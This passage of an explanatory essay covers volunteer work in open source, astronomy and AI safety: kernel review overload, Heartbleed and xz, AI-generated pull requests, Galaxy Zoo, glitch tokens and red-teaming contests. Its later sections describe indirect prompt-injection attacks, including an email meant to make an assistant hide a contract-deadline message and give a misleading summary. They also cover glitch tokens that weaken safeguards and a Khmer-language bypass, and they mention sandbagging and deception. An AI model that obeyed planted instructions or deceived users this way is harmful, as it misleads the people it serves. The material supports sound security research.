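The true share for Linux 7.0 could be as high as 16%, because another 11.7% of the changes came from developers whose employer, if any, is unknown. The Linux Foundation explained the decline by saying that anyone who can get code into the kernel soon receives a job offer. Review is also concentrated in companies. LWN found that over half of the patches in Linux 6.8 passed through maintainers at five companies.

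Linux is still open to strangers, and 807 of the developers who worked on version 7.3 were contributing for the first time. But it is mainly evidence about how to organise contributions from people who don't share an employer, and much weaker evidence about whether unpaid people can keep up the reviewing for decades.

### Too few reviewers

In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the mailing list for memory management, one of the busiest subsystems. The list carried 17,108 emails in 2015 and 49,855 in 2025. They took 20 random discussions from each month of 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 228 discussions containing 1,633 patches. Of these patches, 53.2% had no review, and maintainers had responded to only 23.2%.

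This doesn't mean that half of the kernel goes in unread, because the sample came from one subsystem and includes patches that never went further. Developers also tend to send patches in series, about seven to a discussion in this sample, and a reviewer can comment on a whole series in one reply. A patch with no review of its own may still have been read. Nearly 70% of the discussions got a first reply within five hours.

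The study's evidence that a few people do much of the work is stronger. Maintainers wrote 36.4% of the 3,950 replies, and one maintainer wrote 13.7% of "these responses". That is about 200 replies if the phrase refers to the maintainers' replies, or about 540, more than a third of the maintainers' total, if it refers to all replies.

Automatic tools had not taken over much of the discussion either. In a separate sample of 20 replies per year, people wrote 92.7%. The largest group of replies, 40% of the total, was about the design of a change, such as its trade-offs and the unusual cases it might mishandle.

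One remedy is to appoint more maintainers, though output may not rise in proportion. In 2017 Minghui Zhou and colleagues compared parts of the kernel with different numbers of maintainers and found that output rose only with the square root of the number assigned to a file, so four maintainers got through about twice as much work as one. Some of the shortfall may come from maintainers who are listed but inactive, which is hard to separate from the effect of time spent coordinating in this kind of comparison.

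A later study by Xin Tan, Minghui Zhou and Brian Fitzgerald had a more encouraging result. After the maintainers of the driver for Intel's graphics chips gave a larger group of developers the right to add changes directly, the maintainers' burden fell significantly. The researchers thought this worked partly because the driver also had strict review rules and thorough testing before any change went in. They recommended the model for overloaded subsystems that already have trustworthy candidates.

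That condition is hard to meet. Lin and colleagues found that just 21.5% of patches needed work only a maintainer can do, such as merging, so in principle other developers could do most of the reviewing. But they suggested that in practice most developers don't feel confident enough to review complex patches outside their own area. The subsystem lacks people who understand the code, and giving someone a new title doesn't fix that shortage.

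### Many eyes, Heartbleed and xz

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly notice almost any problem, and someone, perhaps another person, will find the fix obvious. He named this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds.

The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted connections to a large share of the world's websites. The affected feature let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. A volunteer had contributed the feature, and one of OpenSSL's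 core developers had reviewed it. The flawed code was public for two years before anyone reported the bug in April 2014.

Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but very few read its code. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Raymond's defenders can rightly reply that OpenSSL never had enough readers. But people can say the same about any bug that survives, which makes his claim hard to test. Heartbleed does show that the number of users is a poor guide to the number of readers. After the bug was disclosed, large technology companies began to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects.

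The xz backdoor was a different kind of failure, because the reviewer was the attacker. The xz programs compress files, and most Linux systems include them. Lasse Collin had maintained them for years without pay. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

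Few people could have found the malicious program by reading the source code, because it was disguised as compressed test files and the instructions that activated it were in the release packages but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and reported it in March 2024, before the bad versions had reached most stable Linux systems. Having the source code helped him investigate after the slow logins had made him suspicious.

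Many AI safety researchers now rely on a few shared tools, and both failures could happen to these tools. Faulty grading code can run without crashing and produce plausible scores for every team that uses it, just as servers with Heartbleed appeared to work normally. Evaluations also come with large data files that few people inspect, much like the test files in xz. Even when a tool is public, its users need to pay someone to read the code, and all releases, including those from trusted maintainers, should require a second person's approval. Releases should also be built automatically from the public repository, which would have removed one of the places where Jia Tan hid code.

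By 2026, AI bug hunters had brought the Linux kernel close to a record 2,000 reported vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed". *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on kernel bugs, also found that software finds bugs around the clock, while deciding what to do about them depends mostly on maintainers' time.

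Bai and colleagues' data also bear on Raymond's idea that a fix will be obvious to someone. They examined 6,946 fixed bugs that an automatic testing system had found. In about 10% of cases, the fix was outside the directory where the crash appeared. At least 4% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. Most of these bugs may have been easy to fix, but having more people look at the code did not make all of them easy.

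### When a change takes less effort to write than to review

Until recently, a new contributor had to learn the code and the project's rules before sending a patch, so even a bad patch usually came from someone who had made an effort. People can now get a plausible patch by typing a sentence to an AI agent. A maintainer still has to work out whether the patch is correct, and the sender may understand it no better than the maintainer does.

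Bug reports have the same problem. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. He estimated that each takes two to eight hours. At two hours each, 100 reports would take one person five 40-hour weeks.

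In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) tried to count bad pull requests by searching 10,000 popular repositories for those that maintainers had marked, in the title or a label, with words such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. They found only a handful per month until mid-2025, but 342 in May 2026.

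Maintainers merged 11 of these, or 0.6%. This is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because the study included only pull requests that someone had already labelled as junk. Only 13.9% of contributors disclosed at the start that they had used AI. Most of the 1,074 contributors sent only one flagged pull request, so blocking a few repeat offenders would not have stopped most of these pull requests.

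The count is a lower bound because it omits bad pull requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop. Two repositories account for about 42% of the total. The Linux Foundation's October 2026 release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, gives a much higher estimate, that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality AI output, rising to 31% in large projects. But this estimate is based on respondents' impressions. According to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), the survey had 234 respondents, including some contributors who don't maintain any projects. Both sources indicate that the problem is growing, but neither gives a reliable rate.

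In the same survey, people who used AI said it halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. If everyone used it carefully, the balance between writing and reviewing would hardly change. The balance shifts when people skip their own checking and leave all of it to the maintainer.

Some kernel code has lost a reviewer as a result. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would stop reviewing memory management code outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes him as saying that he no longer had the time, given the volume of AI-generated patches. Lin and colleagues had already found too few reviewers in this subsystem. Torvalds is more relaxed. *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reported that he thought AI might not be the only reason for the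 record size of the next release. A few days later he suggested that the worst of the flood might be over.

### The remedies, and what they cost newcomers

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for database queries, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how DataFusion's maintainers responded.

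Andrew Lamb had always tried to give every contributor a proper review, because writing a pull request showed that they cared about the project. He believed this had helped DataFusion build a strong community. He found it "deeply demotivating" when he could no longer keep it up, and he and his colleagues changed several rules:

- Contributors without permission to merge code can have only three pull requests open for review at a time.
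- AI agents may not open pull requests without meaningful human oversight.
- Maintainers quickly close pull requests from prolific authors who ignore questions or paste in unedited AI replies.
- Automatic tests run on the contributor's own allowance of computing time. The project's test jobs had been waiting more than seven hours to start, and they now start within minutes.

Lamb also asks for changes much more often, including on pull requests that someone else has approved. One such request cut a pull request from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made the new behaviour far easier to check. These rules have helped the maintainers choose what to read, but the number of open pull requests was still rising in December.

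The limit of three is fairly gentle. It makes people decide which of their changes matter, and someone with one good fix isn't affected by it. But it applies to every newcomer and not to established maintainers. When reviews take weeks, a careful beginner with four small fixes has to wait to submit the fourth while the first three sit in the queue.

Other projects' filters are harsher. Raskin and colleagues found one repository that does not allow AI-generated code in a first contribution, and a bot that flags people partly because their GitHub account is new. Maintainers closed or flagged 117 of the pull requests, giving no reason except that they looked AI-generated. Only 4.1% of pull request authors protested. The maintainers may nearly always have been right, but beginners who had written their code by hand may also have given up without protesting.

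Disclosure rules can also penalize honest contributors. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a library for displaying text terminals, sent a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its strict guidelines. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) argues that such rules encourage people to hide their tools, and that projects should ask whether the contributor understands and has tested the change. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he is grateful for them because each one shows him a problem that a real user had. Godot's maintainers had reported severe exhaustion from AI-generated submissions earlier in the year, so they had reason to want a rule that was quick to apply.

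De Icaza runs two AI reviewers on each pull request before reading it himself, and says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers now also run several AI models on each patch, and that they decided in October 2026 to drop the requirement to label AI-assisted patches. AI review should make mistakes easier to find. It helps less with the patches that bother Lamb most, which are correct but solve a problem that nobody has. He also thinks that code gets worse when maintainers approve it just because an AI reviewer did.

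The quality of submissions can recover. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, ended its cash rewards for security reports after a flood of bad ones. According to Zorz, the bad reports had stopped by April 2026 and Stenberg was receiving more and more good ones, almost all made with AI. Ending the rewards probably discouraged people who were guessing for money, but AI models also improved over the same months, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

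### Review in an AI safety repository

Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests for AI models, takes contributions through pull requests. The UK AI Security Institute created it with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Most of its evaluations are published ones, rewritten to run on the same software.

Under its guide for contributors in 2025, an evaluation was supposed to come from a credible source, still be hard enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and have a published result for at least one leading model. Contributors had to write automated tests, run their version of the evaluation, and compare its scores with the published ones before a maintainer would merge it.

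The comparison saves the maintainer a lot of reading. If the original paper reports that a model scored 62% and the new version gives it 41%, something is probably wrong, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The comparison also restores some of the effort that contributing used to take. An agent can write the code from a prompt, but someone has to pay for the model to answer the questions, which is a small expense for a laboratory and a larger one for a volunteer.

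Matching scores show that the copy is faithful, but not that the original evaluation measured the right thing. The requirement also excludes most unpublished evaluations, which are what a volunteer with a new idea would submit. That volunteer has to persuade other researchers first, and the collection's maintainers can't do that for them.

Inspect Evals is more modular than the kernel, so a mistake in one evaluation affects only that evaluation's users, while a mistake in memory management can crash the whole system. Its maintainers can therefore let newcomers work on single evaluations with fairly light review. The code that every evaluation shares, such as the functions that grade answers, needs the slower review that kernel developers give to memory management.

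## Unexpected findings by volunteers, from Hanny's Voorwerp to glitch tokens

Most of the projects described so far told contributors fairly precisely what to send, but volunteers also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. Two of Galaxy Zoo's best-known discoveries began this way, as did the discovery of an odd fault in language models.

### Hanny's Voorwerp

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers classified each galaxy by pressing one of six buttons, but they could also post any image on a forum and ask about it. On 13 August 2007, about five weeks after the launch, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel posted a picture of the galaxy IC 2497 and asked, "What's the blue stuff below?"

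The blue patch became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from a Dutch word for "object". William Keel, an astronomer at the University of Alabama who read the forum regularly, recalls in *Contributions to a Galaxy Zoo "oral history"* (2020) that the project's scientists took little interest until near the end of the year, when people began looking for the patch in other sky surveys. At the end of December, Keel photographed it through three colour filters with a remotely controlled telescope. The images confirmed that it was real, but it could still have been a small cloud nearby or an enormous one very far away.

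To find out, the astronomers needed a spectrum, which shows how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. They searched online telescope schedules for anyone they knew who had time on a suitable instrument. One group took a spectrum in the Canary Islands on 8 January 2008, and another took more in California in February.

The spectra showed a cloud of gas at about the same distance as the galaxy. Something as powerful as a quasar had stripped electrons from its atoms. A quasar is an extremely bright galaxy centre, powered by gas falling into a giant black hole, but the centre of IC 2497 looked far too dim to be one. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) argued in *'Hanny's Voorwerp', a quasar light echo?* that the galaxy had contained a quasar that faded within the last 100,000 years. We still see the cloud glowing because the quasar's light took a longer route to us by way of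 the gas. Van Arkel was a co-author of the paper.

The other possibility was that the quasar still shines on the cloud but dust hides the quasar from us. Radio observations reported in *Hanny's Voorwerp* (2010) supported this view. After studying the cloud with the Hubble Space Telescope, Keel, Lintott and colleagues kept to the fading explanation in *The History and Environment of a Faded Quasar* (2012). In 2020 Keel was still surprised by how well that explanation had held up, though he had helped propose it.

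Volunteers soon posted other galaxies with oddly coloured clouds, so Keel organised a search in which volunteers classified 16,000 likely galaxies. Richard Proctor, a volunteer who ran an IT consultancy, set up the software almost overnight. Within six weeks every galaxy had 11 or 12 votes, and six people had looked at all 16,000.

### The Green Peas

Volunteers also kept seeing small green objects, most of which were not interesting. Galaxy Zoo's *Peas in the Universe, Goodwill and a History of Zooite Collaboration* (2009) shows ten examples, only one of which was a genuinely green object. The others included satellite trails and camera errors.

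On 12 August 2007, the day before she asked about the blue patch, van Arkel posted a round green object in a thread she titled "Give peas a chance!" At least two other people had already posted similar objects, but her thread gave everyone a place to collect them. For four months it was mostly puns and pictures.

In December, volunteers in another thread looked up the spectrum of a green object in the survey's public database. One noticed strong light from oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons, and another pointed out that the spectrum didn't look like a quasar's. Kevin Schawinski, one of the project's astronomers, then joined in and confirmed that the peas were galaxies giving off a lot of light at a few wavelengths.

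The volunteers became more systematic after that. Rick Nowell went through the pictures and listed 39 objects with the right kind of spectrum, and later 53. A volunteer called Starry Nite wrote six criteria for identifying a pea. In March, another volunteer, FermatsBrother, wrote a database query that found peas nobody had posted. In the thread's first 11 months, 13 of the 105 people who posted wrote 79% of the posts, so the work was about as concentrated as in the Polymath projects.

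In July 2008 Carolin Cardamone, a graduate student at Yale, asked the forum for a sample to study. The volunteers' lists had become long and inconsistent, so Proctor wrote a sorting program, and in a couple of days people had judged the colour of about 2,000 candidates.

In *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas* (2009), Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues compared about 100 of the volunteers' peas with 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars to work out which colours set them apart. They then searched the survey for objects with those colours and found 251. The survey's software had classified 215 of these as stars because they were too small to have a visible shape. Most of those with clear enough spectra were small galaxies forming stars unusually fast. The paper thanks ten volunteers by name, but none is an author.

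### What the discoveries needed

Galaxy Zoo's votes could not have revealed either discovery, because volunteers had no button for reporting something strange next to a galaxy. They could report it on the forum.

Showing each image to many people also made it more likely that someone would speak up. Keel found that about 12 volunteers had seen the picture of IC 2497, and only one besides van Arkel ever asked about the patch. If each viewer has a one-in-six chance of asking about such an object, the chance that at least one of 12 viewers will ask is 89%. The true rate for strange objects is probably lower, since this one is famous only because somebody did ask.

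The survey's data were public, so volunteers could check spectra and discard most of the camera faults before an astronomer got involved. At least one astronomer, Keel, was also reading the forum. He believes he looked at every galaxy in its image threads, tens of thousands in all, which took him two hours on many workdays. He had joined like any other user, and the founders briefly banned him because they didn't know who he was. Even with Keel reading, more than four months passed before anyone took a follow-up image of the Voorwerp, and almost a year passed before anyone properly studied the peas.

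### Strings that language models could not repeat

The fault in language models became known in early 2023. Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Tokens with related meanings usually end up with similar numbers, so people often picture embeddings as points in space, with related words close together.

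Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted a way to find prompts that would make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this work, they grouped the model's token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each centre to see what the cluster was about. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, report that they kept getting the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", which seemed unrelated to the clusters. Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

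They couldn't explain the strings through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not even repeat them. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and unrelated words.

They then asked that version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 133 caused very strange behaviour, and the other 241 were often just pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

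Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strings had been common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found a list of usernames that included SolidGoldMagikarp and several of the other strings. Another recognised the list as the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times.

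Tokenizers give frequent strings their own tokens, so these usernames each got one. OpenAI probably filtered such comments out of the training text. The names hardly ever appeared in training, so their embeddings ended up more or less meaningless. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, another of the strings, explained in the comments that he had written the program to copy messages from a Pokémon stream.

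One sceptical reader suspected a known effect in which a few points in high-dimensional data are close to many others. That might explain why the strings kept appearing near the centres of clusters, but not why the models couldn't repeat them.

This discovery also depended on access to data. Rumbelow and Watkins could examine the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, similar models with almost the same vocabulary, because both were open-weight. They could then test the strings on OpenAI's closed models. As trainee researchers, they had more expertise than most of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers. The readers who recognised the usernames had to be familiar with an obscure part of Reddit but needed no training in AI.

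### Glitch tokens since 2023

ChatGPT stopped failing in this way by 14 February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. Researchers then began to look for these "glitch tokens" more systematically. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presented ways to detect under-trained tokens automatically, since there was no consistent method for finding them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial.

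In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten open-weight models. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.9% in the recent Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in the older Mistral-7B. This definition is much broader than the one from 2023. A model that miscounts the letters in a token may otherwise handle it normally, so these figures don't mean that thousands of tokens behave like "SolidGoldMagikarp".

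Some of the faults do matter in ordinary use. When someone asked a model about "fortawesome", an icon library, it described a game about building forts. The model got it right when the name was written with a space in the middle, which made the tokenizer produce normal tokens. Tang and colleagues also put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them. The rate fell to 6.1% when the researchers fed in the same text as smaller, normal tokens, which suggests that the glitch tokens themselves weakened the models' safeguards.

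Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum and a LessWrong post, so for closed models people still rely partly on users who notice something odd and report it.

### Users who audit AI systems

Other researchers have tried to organise this kind of discovery. In a user audit, ordinary people try different inputs and report outputs that seem harmful or biased. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for auditing programs that make images from text. The site shows the results of two prompts side by side, lets people see what others have found, and has a form for reporting problems. Others can then discuss each report and try to verify it.

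Before building the website, the researchers watched 11 people test an image generator and gave them a rough version of the side-by-side view, which all of them found helpful. One entered "An African man and his car", suspected that the program was matching objects to the person, and tried again with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. People had more to say about places they had lived and jobs and hobbies they knew. But only one of the 11 drew on personal experience without being told to, so a project may need to ask for it.

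In the main study, 45 people used WeAudit for three weeks to test Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Deng and colleagues then interviewed 10 people who work on generative AI in industry. The interviewees found the reports useful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work. This is encouraging, but the evidence is only their opinion, since the study did not have experts audit Stable Diffusion for comparison.

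The claim that users find failures which experts miss comes mainly from earlier work. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, people with disabilities found that image generators tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues watched 17 teenagers test everyday AI systems and found that the teenagers drew on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of current trends. Most had some computing experience and all were paid, so the study doesn't show what unpaid newcomers would do.

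In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to make shopping chatbots fail. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded, or 14.2% with help from AI agents. Most studies of unexpected findings don't report how often people tried and found nothing.

### How much the famous cases prove

People tell the stories of the Voorwerp, the Green Peas and SolidGoldMagikarp because they ended in discoveries. Nobody counted the forum posts that turned out to show camera faults or the hours astronomers spent on them, and nobody knows how many of the strange chatbot replies people have posted led to no discovery. The cases show that volunteers can make discoveries like these, but not how often to expect them or whether the time spent reading the posts was worth it.

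Some real discoveries may also have gone unexamined. In Science News' *Citizen Astronomy*, Lintott described "a long list of weird things" that volunteers had found, including a "blue banana" that he could not identify and had not yet had a few days to investigate.

A program that searched for unusual colours might have found the Voorwerp without volunteers, because the survey's measurements already showed that it was bright in only one colour band. But people had no particular reason to write such a program until they knew that such objects existed. The peas are better evidence that volunteers' finds came first and a systematic search followed, because Cardamone's team used the volunteers' examples to define their search.

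### Getting more useful reports

A project can make unexpected discoveries more likely by publishing more data than the task requires. An AI safety project that asks volunteers to label short extracts from an agent's work could let them open the full record, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers could look up a galaxy's spectrum.

It also needs a place for free-text reports beside the fixed questions. For AI systems, each report should include the exact input, the model's version, the settings and the date. ChatGPT first repeated one of the glitch tokens, "Smartstocks", as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and after that it stalled, so anyone who checked the first report later would have seen something different. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix, and to know which parts of a system people had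 tested.

Some reports may be dangerous to publish. One reader of the glitch-token post thought such findings should stay private, at least until a company claimed its model was safe, while another saw no harm in publishing ways to break an already public model. Glitch tokens were fairly harmless, but a project should have a private channel for reports that would help someone cause damage.

Somebody must have the job of reading what volunteers report. Lintott told Keel, who had tenure, that he was probably the only team member who could have risked searching for more clouds, since the search might have found nothing. A volunteer project can't count on having someone like that, so it should set aside paid hours for this work. Experienced volunteers can do the first sorting, and Galaxy Zoo's moderators now tell Keel which discussions need his attention.

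Whoever reads the volunteers' reports should also record every one, including repeats and false alarms. Keel at first ignored repeat reports of overlapping galaxies, then realised that they could help him estimate how many the volunteers had missed. Suppose one group of volunteers reports 40 objects, a second group searching the same images reports 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's objects, so if it is equally likely to find any object, its 30 are about half of the total. The total is then about 60, and the two groups together found 50 of them. The real number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to report the most obvious objects.

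## Public contests to make AI systems fail

In a public red-teaming contest, people deliberately look for failures, and those who find the most usually win money. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers found Hanny's Voorwerp by chance while classifying galaxies.

In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants use an attack called indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in something an AI agent will read during a task, such as a web page, and try to get the agent to follow them (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the company's first contest, two years earlier, people only had to get a chatbot to break its rules, and even the best-protected models usually failed within about a day.

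### How a contest works

The newest contest with full results used the same kind of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 simulated situations. In one, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant has written part of one email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, then gives the user a normal-looking summary that omits it.

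Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names. This made it harder to concentrate on a famous target or a weak one.

Most of the situations had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. Another AI model then read the agent's reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed what had happened. Every score had to be above 7. Seven situations used only the program, and two used only the AI judge.

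Organisers can define failure much more loosely. At the 2024 contest at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, people looked for flaws that the model's published description did not mention, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Someone has to read the description and decide whether it covers each flaw, so a program can't check the entries.

The scoring and prizes also affect what people try. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules for a 2025 contest that the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Contestants got credit once for each forbidden behaviour they produced in each model, and speed broke ties. About half of the $171,800 prize fund went to the people with the highest totals. Contestants shared another $45,000 in proportion to their successes, and $25,800 was for being first to produce a whole set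 of behaviours in one model. The remaining money was split into $5,000 for newcomers and $10,000 for cases where a model refused a harmless request.

Finally, organisers have to decide who gets the data. Publishing successful attacks helps outside researchers, but it also helps anyone who wants to use them. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all against an open-weight model, and none of them worked on the closed models. Each company that took part received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. The British and American government institutes received everything.

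### Five contests compared

The table lists this contest and four earlier ones. The figures for the 2025 agent contest come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to make models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, cover the 2023 event at DEF CON 31. The number of participants in OpenAI's contest on the data-science website Kaggle comes from MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

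| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, indirect attacks (results published 2026) | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 | 95 attacks public; the rest to companies and government institutes |
| OpenAI on Kaggle (2025) | over 5,900 | no comparable count | no comparable count | $500,000 | Findings went to a judging panel |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute (2025) | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 | Full data to sponsoring companies; 4,700 attacks chosen for a benchmark |
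| HackAPrompt (2023) | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | about 78,000 | $37,500 | Public |
| DEF CON 31 (2023) | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | Available from the organisers |

Success rates are a poor basis for ranking the contests because they depend on which prompts are counted. In HackAPrompt, 83% of the prompts people entered for the leaderboard worked, but only 8% of those they tried in the practice area did. The models in the 2023 contests are also long out of date.

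OpenAI's contest has no comparable count because teams presented findings to a panel instead of making thousands of scored attempts. The target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that runs on most desktop computers with 16GB of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the kinds of failure OpenAI wanted, including strategic deception and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. These are closer to the central worries of alignment research than a leaked password is, but they are harder to judge.

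### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Contestants can also look for a general kind of failure instead of ways to break a particular system. Language models usually improve with size, but contestants in the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which larger models do worse.

According to the organisers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants had to submit a set of test questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The contest had two rounds, so entrants could use reviewers' comments from the first to improve their entries for the second. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. They gave third prizes to 11 tasks and awarded no grand or second prizes.

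In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model is given a description of someone who took a bet with terrible odds and happened to win, and must say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Among the models available at the time, larger ones were more likely to be misled by the lucky result. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed this trend and answered the questions correctly.

Other findings reversed too. For *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Google researchers ran the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power as the ones in the contest. On six of the tasks, performance fell at first and then rose again with the largest models, though on many of these the largest model did no better than the smallest, or only slightly better. On four others, performance still got steadily worse as models grew.

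The contestants found real faults in the models they tested, but most of the trends did not continue in much larger models. The contestants had no way to test models that large, so it took a company that had them to discover this.

### Why the task suits volunteers

Breaking a model is very modular work because contestants don't need to know what anyone else has tried. The 2025 rules banned them from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. Failed attempts also take up almost none of the organisers' time because a program can discard them in seconds, whereas a bad pull request can take a maintainer an afternoon to review.

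In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts and showed no sign of leveling off by the end.

Organisers can also make success easy to recognise by choosing the goal well. In HackAPrompt, contestants tried to make a model print the set phrase "I have been PWNED", which a program can look for. The phrase stood in for harmful text, so nobody had to produce any. However, a model that prints a harmless phrase might still refuse to print something dangerous.

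Variety among the contestants helps because they try different things. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, held a contest in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated apps (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). One person working in English needed over an hour and 58 different approaches to get the information from one app. In Khmer, the same app revealed it in reply to the first simple question. This is a single example, but a team of English speakers would probably never have found this weakness.

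ITPro Today reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the DEF CON 31 event, believes public events bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team.

A crowd may also be useful mainly for finding a few unusually good people. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results. They also identified five groups of attacks that worked in several situations with only small wording changes. In four of the groups, every attack came from one person.

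A drop in the number of people able to take part would therefore be a problem. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested.

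### Mistaken successes and near-copies

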